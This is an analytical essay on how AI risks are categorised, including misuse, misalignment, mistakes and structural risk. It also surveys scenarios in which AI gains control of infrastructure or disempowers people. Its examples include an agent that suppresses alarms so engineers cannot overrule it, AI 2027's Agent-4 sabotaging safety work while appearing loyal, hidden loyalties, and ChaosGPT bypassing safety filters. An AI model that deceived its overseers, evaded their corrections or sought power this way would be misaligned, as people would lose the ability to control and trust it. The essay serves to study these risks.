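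The Uber crash doesn't clearly pass this test, since one stubborn engineer might have kept the emergency brake enabled. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it to show that incentives can contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. Structure is therefore more a further question to ask about harms that already seem to be accidents or misuse than a third category.

### Later schemes

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) named four sources of catastrophe: malicious use (an intentional cause), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). These labels closely resemble Yampolskiy's four reasons, except that the "environment" now meant competition between companies and states, whereas Yampolskiy had mostly meant cosmic rays and signals from aliens. The paper also separated rogue AI from accidents in badly run organisations.

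Google DeepMind's scheme starts from the question of which actor, if any, has bad intent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define four areas:

- Misuse, where a user instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes, where the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
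- Structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and which changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented.

Loss of control is missing from the list because Shah and colleagues group harms by the kind of remedy they need, but regard loss of control as a concrete type of outcome, like a cyberattack. However, they count "unintended, active loss of control" as part of misalignment. They also say the areas overlap and don't cover everything.

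The distinction between a misaligned system and a mistaken one depends largely on the word "knowingly". Shah and colleagues use it very broadly, to include a bias that the model learned in training and follows by something like instinct. An investigator may therefore have to establish what a system knew before classifying it, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The meaning of "accident" has meanwhile narrowed. In 2016 a misaligned agent was considered a typical cause of accidents, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from both misuse and misalignment. It compares accidents to the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft through a single missing hyphen.

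Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, replaced the categories with seven dimensions. These include intent, whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether it comes from one agent or many, and whether the system succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted. Chin rates cyberattacks as intentional and gradual loss of control as unintentional, but rates intent as "variable" for sudden loss of control, because a system need only be competent enough to carry out a catastrophic plan. A sudden loss of control may therefore be intended or unintended.

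Chin offers the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. One large sell order set off selling by high-frequency trading programs, and American share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. Although the fall took minutes, traders had spent years handing the market over to the programs. Chin accepts that the comparison is loose, since nobody died or lost their autonomy.

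The largest collection of such schemes shows little agreement about whether AI systems or humans are to blame. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) developed Yampolskiy's approach into a classification by entity, intent and timing, and by March 2026 they had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of the risks they could classify, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans, with the rest unclear or arising from both. Intentional and unintentional causes each made up 35%. These figures count entries in other people's lists, so they don't measure how often each kind of harm happens or how bad it is. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent readers would classify new risks in the same way.

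### The quarrel over the word "accident"

David Krueger, an AI researcher, rejected the basic division in a 2023 forum post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger argued that the word "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when it may come from an obvious risk that people didn't take seriously enough. Krueger added in the discussion that a known side effect is not an accident.

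Several readers understood the word "accident" differently. John Wentworth associated it with industrial accidents, which often come from obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Sebastian Farquhar thought Krueger meant negligent but unintended harm, which falls somewhere between accident and misuse. Two years later, Shah and Farquhar co-wrote the Google DeepMind scheme, which uses the terms "mistakes" and "misalignment" instead of "accidents".

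Steven Byrnes defended the distinction between accident and misuse because newcomers who hear that an AGI might kill everyone tend to assume that somebody would have told it to, and they need a word for the case where nobody did. But he agreed that the two categories don't cover everything. For example, the generals of two countries might each order an AGI to win a war, and everyone might die in the crossfire. Both systems would have done roughly what the generals asked, and neither general need have been malicious. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say that the designers had intended this outcome, and suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications.

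Part of this disagreement is about blame, which can be set aside. Whether a person wanted the harm is a question of fact, though sometimes a hard one. Someone who didn't want it may still deserve blame for not knowing better, but that is a separate question.

### Intent and control are separate questions

In misuse, a person intends the harm and the system serves that person, whereas in loss of control no person is directing the harm as it happens. This distinction is enough for most simple cases, but it combines the question of whether someone intended the harm with the question of whether anyone can still control the system. The answers can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

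| | Somebody can still direct or stop the system | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| A person intended the harm | Misuse with an obedient tool, such as an agent that attacks a port and stops on command | Misuse that has become loss of control, such as a destructive agent released with no means of recall |
| No person intended the harm | A contained accident, such as faulty pump software that staff switch off | Unintended loss of control, such as a misaligned agent that keeps running on machines its operators can't reach |

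People who contrast misuse with loss of control usually compare the top left of the table with the bottom right and overlook the top right, where both occur. A malicious person may not want to keep control, or may try to keep it and fail.

In any real case, we also need to specify who "somebody" is. The user has full control of the agent while it attacks the port, though it may look exactly like a rogue machine to the port's managers. The user could be arrested, paid or persuaded, and could then call the agent off. Nobody could call off a system in the right-hand column.

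The table does not show whether people can regain control later. Engineers may stop a fault at once but need a year to replace the equipment it destroyed. An agent that nobody can stop today may run out of money for servers next week.

### One power cut with four causes

If a region's transmission lines disconnected one after another on a winter evening and two million people lost electricity, the blackout could have come about in at least four ways.

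An extortionist might have stolen a contractor's password and told an AI agent to keep the circuit breakers open until the utility paid, and the agent obeyed. The extortionist intended the blackout and could end it with one instruction, while the utility could end it by cancelling the password and closing the breakers by hand. The remedies deal with the extortionist and their access to the agent and the grid. AI companies can check who their customers are, train models to refuse such requests and watch for people who make them, and utilities can protect their passwords. Training the agent to follow its user's wishes more faithfully would only make it more useful to the extortionist.

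In a different version, the utility itself runs the agent, which its developer trained to prevent overloads. The agent has learned that a line carrying no current can't overload. It has also learned that engineers overrule it when they see alarms, so it suppresses the alarms and disconnects the lines. Nobody at the utility or the developer wanted this. If the engineers kept separate controls that the agent can't touch, they can stop it. Otherwise, perhaps nobody can. Checking customers doesn't help, because the customer is the utility, which has done nothing wrong. Better training might help, and so might a backup that Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security, which is to treat the AI as an untrusted insider, limit its permissions and monitor what it does.

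Engineers don't need such suspicion when the cause is a plain fault. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that runs a power grid and doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. In the imagined region, the current then shifts to neighbouring lines, which disconnect in turn. Nobody intended the blackout, and the agent isn't resisting anyone, so engineers can switch it off as soon as they notice, though the burnt line still needs repair. Ordinary safety engineering fits this case well. Engineers can test the agent thoroughly, introduce it gradually, and have a separate program check each action against safe limits before it takes effect.

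Finally, the automation might have worked as designed. A storm damages two lines, and the software, unable to handle the new conditions, returns control to operators who haven't run the grid by hand for years. Every utility in the country cut its control-room staff because its competitors had, and the operators are now too few and too slow to stop the failure from spreading. Nobody intended the blackout, and there is no misbehaving system to stop. Turning off the automation earlier would have made things worse. A regulator could require every utility to keep enough staff and practise manual control, so that no company loses business by doing so. But if one manager could easily have paid for the practice sessions and didn't, the cause is negligence, and calling it structural would wrongly excuse the manager.

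The extortionist's agent and the misaligned one might leave similar traces, since investigators would see software opening breakers in both cases. They would be hard to tell apart during a crisis, and a wrong guess would hurt the response, because offering to pay is pointless if there is no extortionist.

### Cases that fit badly

No scheme discusses all of the following cases, so some entries in the table apply a scheme's definitions to a case it doesn't discuss.

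| Case | Yampolskiy | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone releases an agent that nobody can recall | On purpose | Malicious use | Misuse, and also misalignment if the agent knowingly does harm |
| Someone steals a model | On purpose | Organisational risk for the theft, malicious use for what the thief does | Misuse |
| A model is secretly loyal to one person | On purpose | Malicious use | Misalignment if the developer didn't know, no clear place if it did |
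| An attacker's tool exceeds its orders | On purpose, then by mistake or independently | Malicious use, then rogue AI | Misuse combined with misalignment or a mistake |
| A company deploys a system recklessly | By mistake | AI race or organisational risk | Mistake, misalignment or structural risk, depending on the details |

Deliberate release has a small precedent. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project called ChaosGPT got around the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it did no damage because it couldn't plan far ahead, break into computers or spread.

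Hendrycks and colleagues classify such releases as malicious use, but they also describe people who might free an AI without wishing anyone harm. Some believe that machines are humanity's rightful successors, and others may come to think that AI systems deserve freedom. Yampolskiy likewise imagines activists who help a dangerous system escape from a laboratory out of sincere belief. These people intend the loss of control but not the deaths that may follow, so "malicious" is the wrong word, and their case falls between the two rows of the grid. The label is also of little use once the agent is loose, because punishing the person who released it won't bring it back.

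When someone steals a model, control passes from the developer to the thief. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a thief who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) is effectively in the position of its designer and can retrain it for new purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues list theft among organisational risks, but their own story about a leaked biology model, which extremists use to design a virus, appears in the chapter on malicious use. These classifications are consistent because the theft and the attack are different events with different remedies. Shah and colleagues add a harder case, in which a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, and count it as both misuse and misalignment.

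A hidden loyalty is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer secretly trains a model to obey one person while it appears to serve everybody. When that person gives the order, the agent at the utility starts to ignore its operators, who will probably conclude that it has gone rogue, even though it is doing what that person wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define alignment relative to a target, meaning the person or group whose goals the system is supposed to share. Under this definition, a system whose target is one person can be perfectly aligned and give no weight to anyone else.

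Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment in relation to the developer's intent. If a rogue employee planted the loyalty, the model counts as misaligned because it acts against what the company wanted. But if the head of the company planted it, and the company's intent is whatever its head wants, the harm isn't against the developer's intent and neither definition applies. This looks like the most serious gap in the scheme, because it leaves out the case where the developer is the adversary. Other writers allow for that case. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung include designers among the people who may misuse an AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations.

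An AI agent can also do more damage than an attacker asked for. For example, an extortionist might tell an agent to lock a utility's billing records, and the agent might also find a route into the control network and shut that down. In the discussion of Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger argued that a would-be dictator's failure to align an AI belongs under accidents, because it doesn't matter what you wanted to do with an AI that you can't steer. That seems right when the plan fails completely, but it is less convincing for the extortionist, who did get the billing records locked. One could call the incident misuse until the agent left the billing system and an accident afterwards. The accident would become a loss of control if the extortionist could no longer stop the agent. The extortionist may still deserve blame for the whole incident.

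Reckless deployment is also hard to classify. Suppose engineers warn that an agent sometimes ignores commands to stop, but managers put it in charge of a power grid anyway because a competitor is about to do the same, and it causes a blackout. The 2016 definition requires an accident to be "unexpected", so a blackout that the engineers predicted may not qualify. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the same blackout might count as intentional even though everyone hoped to avoid it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention recklessness in their chapter on malicious use, with the example of an enthusiastic team that publishes a biology model, but the competitive pressure on the managers fits their AI race category.

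The simplest fix is probably to record what people wanted separately from what they foresaw. The managers didn't want the blackout, but they had good reason to expect one. Recording the two separately makes it possible to blame people for recklessness without accusing them of malice. That distinction became important in 2026, when people disputed what to call an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

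### Why a safeguard against one cause can miss another

In May 2023, contributors to an online forum tried to estimate how much of the danger from AI came from loss of control and how much from other causes, which might not deserve much attention if loss of control accounted for almost all of it. They took public forecasts to imply a 26% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, then divided this up using their own guesses about competition, the speed of progress, the number of leading systems and whether those systems would be aligned.

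| Chance, if AGI arrives by 2070 | From loss of control | From other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from which humanity never recovers | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Catastrophe from which it recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% |

On these figures, loss of control accounts for about a third of the catastrophes but nearly half of the permanent ones. Around 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes would be permanent, compared with 35% of the others. The numbers come from multiplying guesses together, so the near tie in the top row means little. The contributors also had to put every catastrophe in one category or the other, and they counted a nuclear war as loss of control if a misaligned AI helped cause it. Still, someone would need fairly confident views to justify working on only one of the two categories.

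Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a misaligned AGI might take power for itself but would be of little use to a tyrant, because it wouldn't reliably carry out the tyrant's plans. Alignment removes that obstacle. They don't think the conflict is inevitable. If an AGI were aligned with everyone whose interests matter, it wouldn't ignore any of them. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a system whose goals match its user's today but don't follow them as they change would be less useful for a long conspiracy. But a partly aligned system could also pose both risks, if it is obedient enough to help with a single devastating attack and still inclined to seek power.

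They think many current techniques do involve this trade-off in practice. Training models to be helpful and honest makes them more useful to everyone, including criminals. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. Someone who steals the weights can use the same alignment methods to make the model loyal to them. Their argument is stronger on the direction of the effect than on its size, because they don't estimate how much misuse any technique adds.

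Conversely, safeguards against misuse can miss harm that comes from the model itself. Shah and colleagues propose testing these safeguards by having a team try to misuse the model and seeing how far it gets, but a model could resist every attempt and still misbehave when no one has asked it to. Restricting the model to approved users doesn't prevent this either, and it may concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that restricting AI to a trusted minority to prevent terrorism could lead to entrenched totalitarian rule.

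Remedies for plain mistakes can also conflict with the other remedies. Shah and colleagues list more capable AI as one such remedy, since a more capable system would notice that the line needs maintenance. But it would also be more useful to the extortionist and harder to contain if it were misaligned.

Some measures work against several causes. Good security for a model's weights protects them from theft and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Hard limits on which breakers an agent can open reduce the damage from sabotage, misalignment and bugs. Having staff who can still run the grid by hand helps a utility in all four versions of the blackout, but catching an extortionist or retraining an agent takes other measures.

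## How an AI system could come to hold infrastructure, scenarios of 2019 to 2025

In three of the four imagined blackouts, the utility itself had put the software in charge of the grid, and only the extortionist's agent had to break in. Similarly, in the best-known scenarios of AI takeover, the AI systems do some hacking but get most of their power because people hand it over, and they keep it because taking it back would cause harm.

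### Four routes to control

An AI system could break into the networks that run a grid or a waterworks, as human hackers already do. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that people using AI would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has yet caused. They could do it by damaging critical equipment, or by setting off a cascading blackout and then keeping it going. GovAI finds no single technical bottleneck for either method and thinks the main constraint is operational. The report is about misuse, but a rogue agent would be attacking the same grid. Holding the grid would probably be harder than wrecking it, because the agent would have to keep the electricity flowing while engineers tried to remove it.

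An agent that the utility has installed doesn't need to break in. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish the deployment context people give such a system (its purpose and where it runs), its affordances (the means it has of acting on the world) and its permissions (what it may do with them). At a waterworks, an agent might have a connection to the valves but permission only to read their positions. A manager tired of approving every change might then let it move the valves. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to produce many such decisions. Eventually society may reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could acquire by themselves, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. Either misalignment or a malfunction could then trigger a disaster, so solving alignment would not remove the danger.

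A system can also get people to do things for it. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that an AI could become rich and hire them, and that such jobs might even improve the employees' lives. Persuasion matters more than money in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Their AI does "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", and they think the story would still make sense if it were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. They avoid assuming that a machine could talk anyone into anything.

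People may also come to depend on an AI system so deeply that they can't switch it off without serious harm to themselves, even if it doesn't resist. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) compares this to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to protect the trees. It also mentions the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. Butler made the same point about machines much earlier.

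### Christiano's two kinds of failure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow failure and a sudden one in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought both were more realistic than the usual picture of a malicious machine that surprises its creators.

In the slow version, AI systems become good at pursuing what is easy to measure. Trial and error can reduce *reported* crimes more easily than it can prevent crime, and machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful. An automated police force might therefore hide its failures and suppress complaints. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the economy grows more complex, they need AI to work out what to fix, and that AI is also pursuing something easy to measure. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, so thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. A state that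 slows down falls behind its rivals. People gradually lose the ability to influence where society is going, perhaps without any clear point at which they lose it.

In the sudden version, some of the systems seek influence. Such a system has a strong incentive to do well in training and look harmless, so a test for good behaviour may favour systems that are good at passing tests. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce them. He was somewhat reassured that developers modify systems gradually, so they might get one that roughly does the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to pretend to. If they don't, influence-seeking systems spread through companies, police forces and armies because they are useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. People may handle the small failures so well that no medium-sized one occurs to warn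 them.

Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack pushes a few of them into conditions they weren't trained for. Their failures disrupt other systems, and the influence-seeking ones stop cooperating because they can now gain more from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. Failures also cascade in ordinary blackouts, but the software that ran the grid doesn't usually compete with the engineers restoring it.

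Christiano also imagined a version without any visible catastrophe. Military leaders give an order and find that the automated institutions beneath them ignore it. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same institutions.

### The production web

Critch and Russell describe a loss of control that no individual system needs to plan. They begin with a story about an algorithm that predicts who will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom then steal because they can't find work, and their arrests make the predictions look right. One group of people loses power although nobody planned it. Critch and Russell then ask how the same thing could happen to everyone.

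One scenario begins with software that helps managers run companies. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job, and within a few years software and robots can do nearly any job faster and more cheaply than people. Life improves in most countries, and many of those who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire. Companies that keep human workers can't match their competitors' prices, so they automate or close.

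In Critch and Russell's "production web" scenario, automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they can agree quickly. A group of them in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and freight, together with robotic factories, gradually becomes able to supply all its own needs. The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that they learned from imitating human executives. Auditors can't find human-readable records, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are too well protected and too necessary to stop. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. The best outcome Critch and Russell offer at this point is a shutdown that causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

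The story depends heavily on the companies becoming self-sufficient. A real utility needs permits, land and contracts that courts will enforce, and a government could refuse these long before the company could do without them. Critch and Russell would probably agree, since they propose regulation as the remedy. They compare it to American food rules, which protect people from amounts of lead too small for a diner to notice. Much therefore depends on whether governments can act while the automated companies are still making nearly everyone better off.

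### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a faster scenario with a clear villain. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. At publication, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its AI research. One of its systems, Agent-4, becomes better than any human researcher and acquires goals that its developers didn't intend. It doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because it will get more responsibility by staying and appearing loyal. It also runs the company's cybersecurity. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it.

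In the *AI 2027* ending where the race continues, Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 offers to improve power plants and data centres, help the military and lobby the government, and OpenBrain gives it more autonomy over all of these. By December 2027 it could perhaps launch a coup, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it keeps making itself useful. By the middle of 2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always give it. The United States rapidly builds robots on the AI's advice. Once there are enough robots, the AI releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

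In the other ending, the company slows down and switches to AI systems whose reasoning people can read. The superintelligence it then builds is aligned with a small committee of company leaders and officials, so humans keep control, but only through that committee. The committee uses its power fairly well, which readers may find optimistic.

The takeover in the race ending looks sudden only at the very end. People could probably have stopped the AI until about Christmas 2027, and they chose to give it almost everything it gained before then. The speed is the most speculative part of the story, since ordinary ambition and the presence of a competitor are enough to explain why people would hand over control.

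### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a villain or even a disaster. Its co-authors include Krueger, who had objected to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse. The paper argues that these systems serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People can influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thinking, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. If AI does the work and the thinking, this influence fades, and people's deliberate influence may fade too.

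Changes in the three systems can then reinforce each other. Suppose companies replace most of their staff with AI, and a growing share of income goes to companies instead of households. The companies spend some of that income on lobbying and media. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to care what former workers want. AI-made news and entertainment present all this as normal, which affects how people vote and what they buy. New laws then make it easier to automate, and companies replace more staff. A problem in one system weakens the others that might have corrected it, so people can't rely on an election to fix the economy if economic power has already shaped the election.

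Kulveit and colleagues think that, late in this process, people could lose so much influence over resources that infrastructure and supply chains stop meeting their needs, and they struggle to obtain even the necessities of life. Chin describes a simpler pathway of the same kind, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to survive. In both accounts, infrastructure such as waterworks might still function but serve only customers who can pay.

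One objection is that institutions sometimes look after people they don't need, as rich democracies do when they spend a great deal on pensioners. But pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old themselves, so the example doesn't show what would happen if almost everybody became unnecessary at once.

People would also have AI advisers that could warn them and help them organise. In the forum discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a contributor wondered whether problems of collective action get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If local governments in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might invent cleverer ways of committing to threats. The argument seems to depend on this question, and nobody has much evidence about it.

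*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts also assume, explicitly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A slow process leaves more time for a financial crash, a war or a change of government to interrupt it. This is only partly reassuring, because Christiano expected the sudden collapse in his scenario to begin with such a shock.

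### What people would lose

Bales noticed that arguments about takeover often assume that if AI gains power, people lose it. Power to do things doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes rich while making other people healthier. Power *over* others, however, requires someone to be subject to it. The usual argument that AI will seek power concerns power to do things, so we need further reasons to think that people would end up with less.

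Bales then separates three ways in which they might:

- Domination, where AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation, where people lose the ability to build decent lives, including access to food and shelter.
- Disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

Bales applies these only to AI systems that actively seize power, but they also help to compare the gradual stories.

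| | *What failure looks like* | Production web | *AI 2027*, race ending | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How AI gains its hold | People automate companies, police and armies because it works | Competition makes companies automate fully, including utilities and freight | Leaders give it authority in order to beat China | It replaces people in the economy, culture and the state |
| Must an AI seek power? | Only in the sudden version | No | Yes | No |
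| Why people don't stop it | They disagree about whether anything is wrong | They can't agree when to act | The evidence is circumstantial and a rival is close | The institutions they would use are weakening too |
| When it is too late | When society couldn't recover from many systems failing together | When the companies are too necessary and well protected | Around the end of 2027 | At no definite point |
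| What people lose | Disenfranchisement, with incapacitation if there is a collapse | Disenfranchisement, then incapacitation | Disenfranchisement and some domination, then their lives | Disenfranchisement, possibly then incapacitation |

In these scenarios, people usually become disenfranchised before any infrastructure fails, at a time when they may be better off than ever. Anyone watching for a blackout as the first sign of trouble would probably miss the disenfranchisement.

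The scope of the AI's goal also matters. Bales argues that a system with a narrow goal, such as advising on one stock trade within the next minute, would gain little from running civilisation. A system with the goal of making as much money as possible, for ever, might treat even slight human interference as a threat. Whether training produces such unlimited goals is an open empirical question, and Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably.

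### What RAND found an AI would need

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether an AI could physically cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it for Scientific American in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

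An AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, because people are too numerous and too scattered. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. However, the team thought an AI could probably kill everyone with a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, provided it could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. It could also make the planet uninhabitable by producing a few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases, provided nobody noticed the factories making them.

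They concluded that the AI would need all of four things:

- An objective to cause extinction.
- Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.
- The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

According to Vermeer, none of these scenarios could happen by accident, though someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that the same study found an AI could still cause considerable devastation under less demanding conditions, namely if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

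Holding infrastructure requires much less of an AI than causing extinction. An AI could control a country's electricity without aiming to kill anyone, and it could depend on human engineers as long as they kept coming to work. Of RAND's four requirements, it clearly needs only control of the physical systems, and it may not need to deceive anyone if people have handed over that control willingly. The study is therefore good evidence that killing everyone would be difficult, but weak evidence about uncontrolled AGI in general.

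Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues against RAND that extinction would be easy once an AI had taken control, because the AI could order some people to kill others and would have billions of years to finish. This may be true after a complete takeover, but the argument assumes that the AI already has the kind of sovereignty that skeptics of a takeover think it could never get.

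### Could people simply stop maintaining it?

An AI depends on people to make its chips, repair its data centers and operate the power stations that supply its electricity. If it ruined the economy, it might soon ruin itself, and if it misbehaved, people could refuse to keep it running. This dependence is probably the most intuitive objection to the loss-of-control scenario, and it does rule out some versions of it. For example, an AI that caused a long, general blackout in 2026 would lose its own power once the backup generators ran out of fuel.

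In *AI 2027*, the AI waits for robots before it attacks anyone. How long it would have to wait is uncertain. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, discusses the sceptics' view that regulation and the time needed to build factories will stop AI from changing the economy quickly. Even a superintelligence would need time to build them. However, it could also use existing robots that belong to others. A RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that millions of robots already in use could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It adds that existing good practice for networked machines could reduce the danger if people apply it properly.

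Until there are enough robots, people can do the work. Bales compares an AI that needs human labour to a country that wants what another country produces. The country could use force, but war is expensive and it might lose, so it may prefer to trade. People could also ally with other AI systems against an aggressive one. This makes violent domination less likely while AI still needs people, but it does much less to prevent dependence, which trade tends to increase. A technician with a steady salary for replacing processors may not know that the company's management has lost control of it.

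Bales also thinks that AI may be both able to control people and likely to gain from it only within a limited range of ability. A weaker AI would fail, and a stronger one would have little use for human labour and little fear of human resistance. The stronger AI might leave people alone, or it might change the world in ways that harmed them, since it would have one less reason to keep them well.

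A more immediate defence is to disconnect a plant from the network and run it by hand. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers manually and restored power within hours. This worked because the companies still had manual controls and staff who knew how to use them. A utility that gives up either to save money loses this defence, as in the imagined storm. Christiano thought that only an explicit, large-scale effort would keep people able to cope without their machines, and that it might be very expensive.

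Infrastructure is also varied and local. A water company in one town may use different pumps, software and passwords from its neighbour, so an AI that got into one would have to start again with the next. GovAI's comparison with past attacks is consistent with this, since even successful attackers have never blacked out anything close to a whole country for a week. But different plants often buy the same software, so one fault can affect many of them at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks worldwide on the same day. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about AI embedded in essential infrastructure, where a failure could spread from one network to another.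 If most utilities end up using agents built on two or three models, even those with different equipment could share the same weaknesses.

These defences seem strong against an AI that attacks today's infrastructure from outside, but they are much weaker against a system that people have relied on for a decade. The physical objection therefore makes a sudden seizure of infrastructure look unlikely in the near future, but does little to rule out the slower scenarios.

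### How much AI runs already

Evidence from 2026 on how far people have given AI systems control of infrastructure is patchy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites a survey in which almost a quarter of companies that use AI were using agents at least moderately. That figure covers many kinds of business, and an agent that drafts invoices for a freight company does not control the freight.

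The familiar uses of AI in infrastructure are narrower. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* mentions forecasting demand for utilities, routing traffic on transport networks and detecting intrusions. Most of this is specialised machine learning, and some is used only for advice. A writer on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, opposes letting AI agents operate the grid. The writer asks how anyone could establish beforehand that an agent able to disconnect a line in an emergency won't take some rogue action. Suppliers of ordinary software can fix a known flaw or at least warn customers about it, but nobody can do either for a flaw they have no way to find.

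None of this puts a general-purpose AI in charge of a country's electricity or freight. But a system that only advises can gain control in practice without anyone changing its permissions. If a control room has accepted every recommendation for three years, the operator who clicks "approve" may no longer be able to judge when to refuse.

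## How official texts defined loss of control, 2023 to 2026

Whether the operator who approves every recommendation has lost control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for governments, describes a "passive" loss of control in which people trust a system so much that they stop checking its decisions. But the report's formal definition requires the systems to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A utility that can still switch the software off has a fairly clear way to regain control, so its case doesn't seem to meet the formal definition.

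The definitions in other official texts differ even more. The broadest cover an AI system that disobeys a single instruction, while the narrowest apply only if nobody can contain the system or if regaining control would be enormously expensive.

### The definitions

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named misuse, loss of control and societal harms as separate risks of the most advanced AI. Researchers were already dividing AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks. The government's list is similar, except that loss of control is an outcome rather than a cause.

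In 2024, an action plan that the US State Department had commissioned from the company Gladstone AI described loss of control as a failure in which a future system becomes "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The 2025 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, describes advanced systems "such as AGI" coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues quote both texts in their comparison of definitions from law and research.

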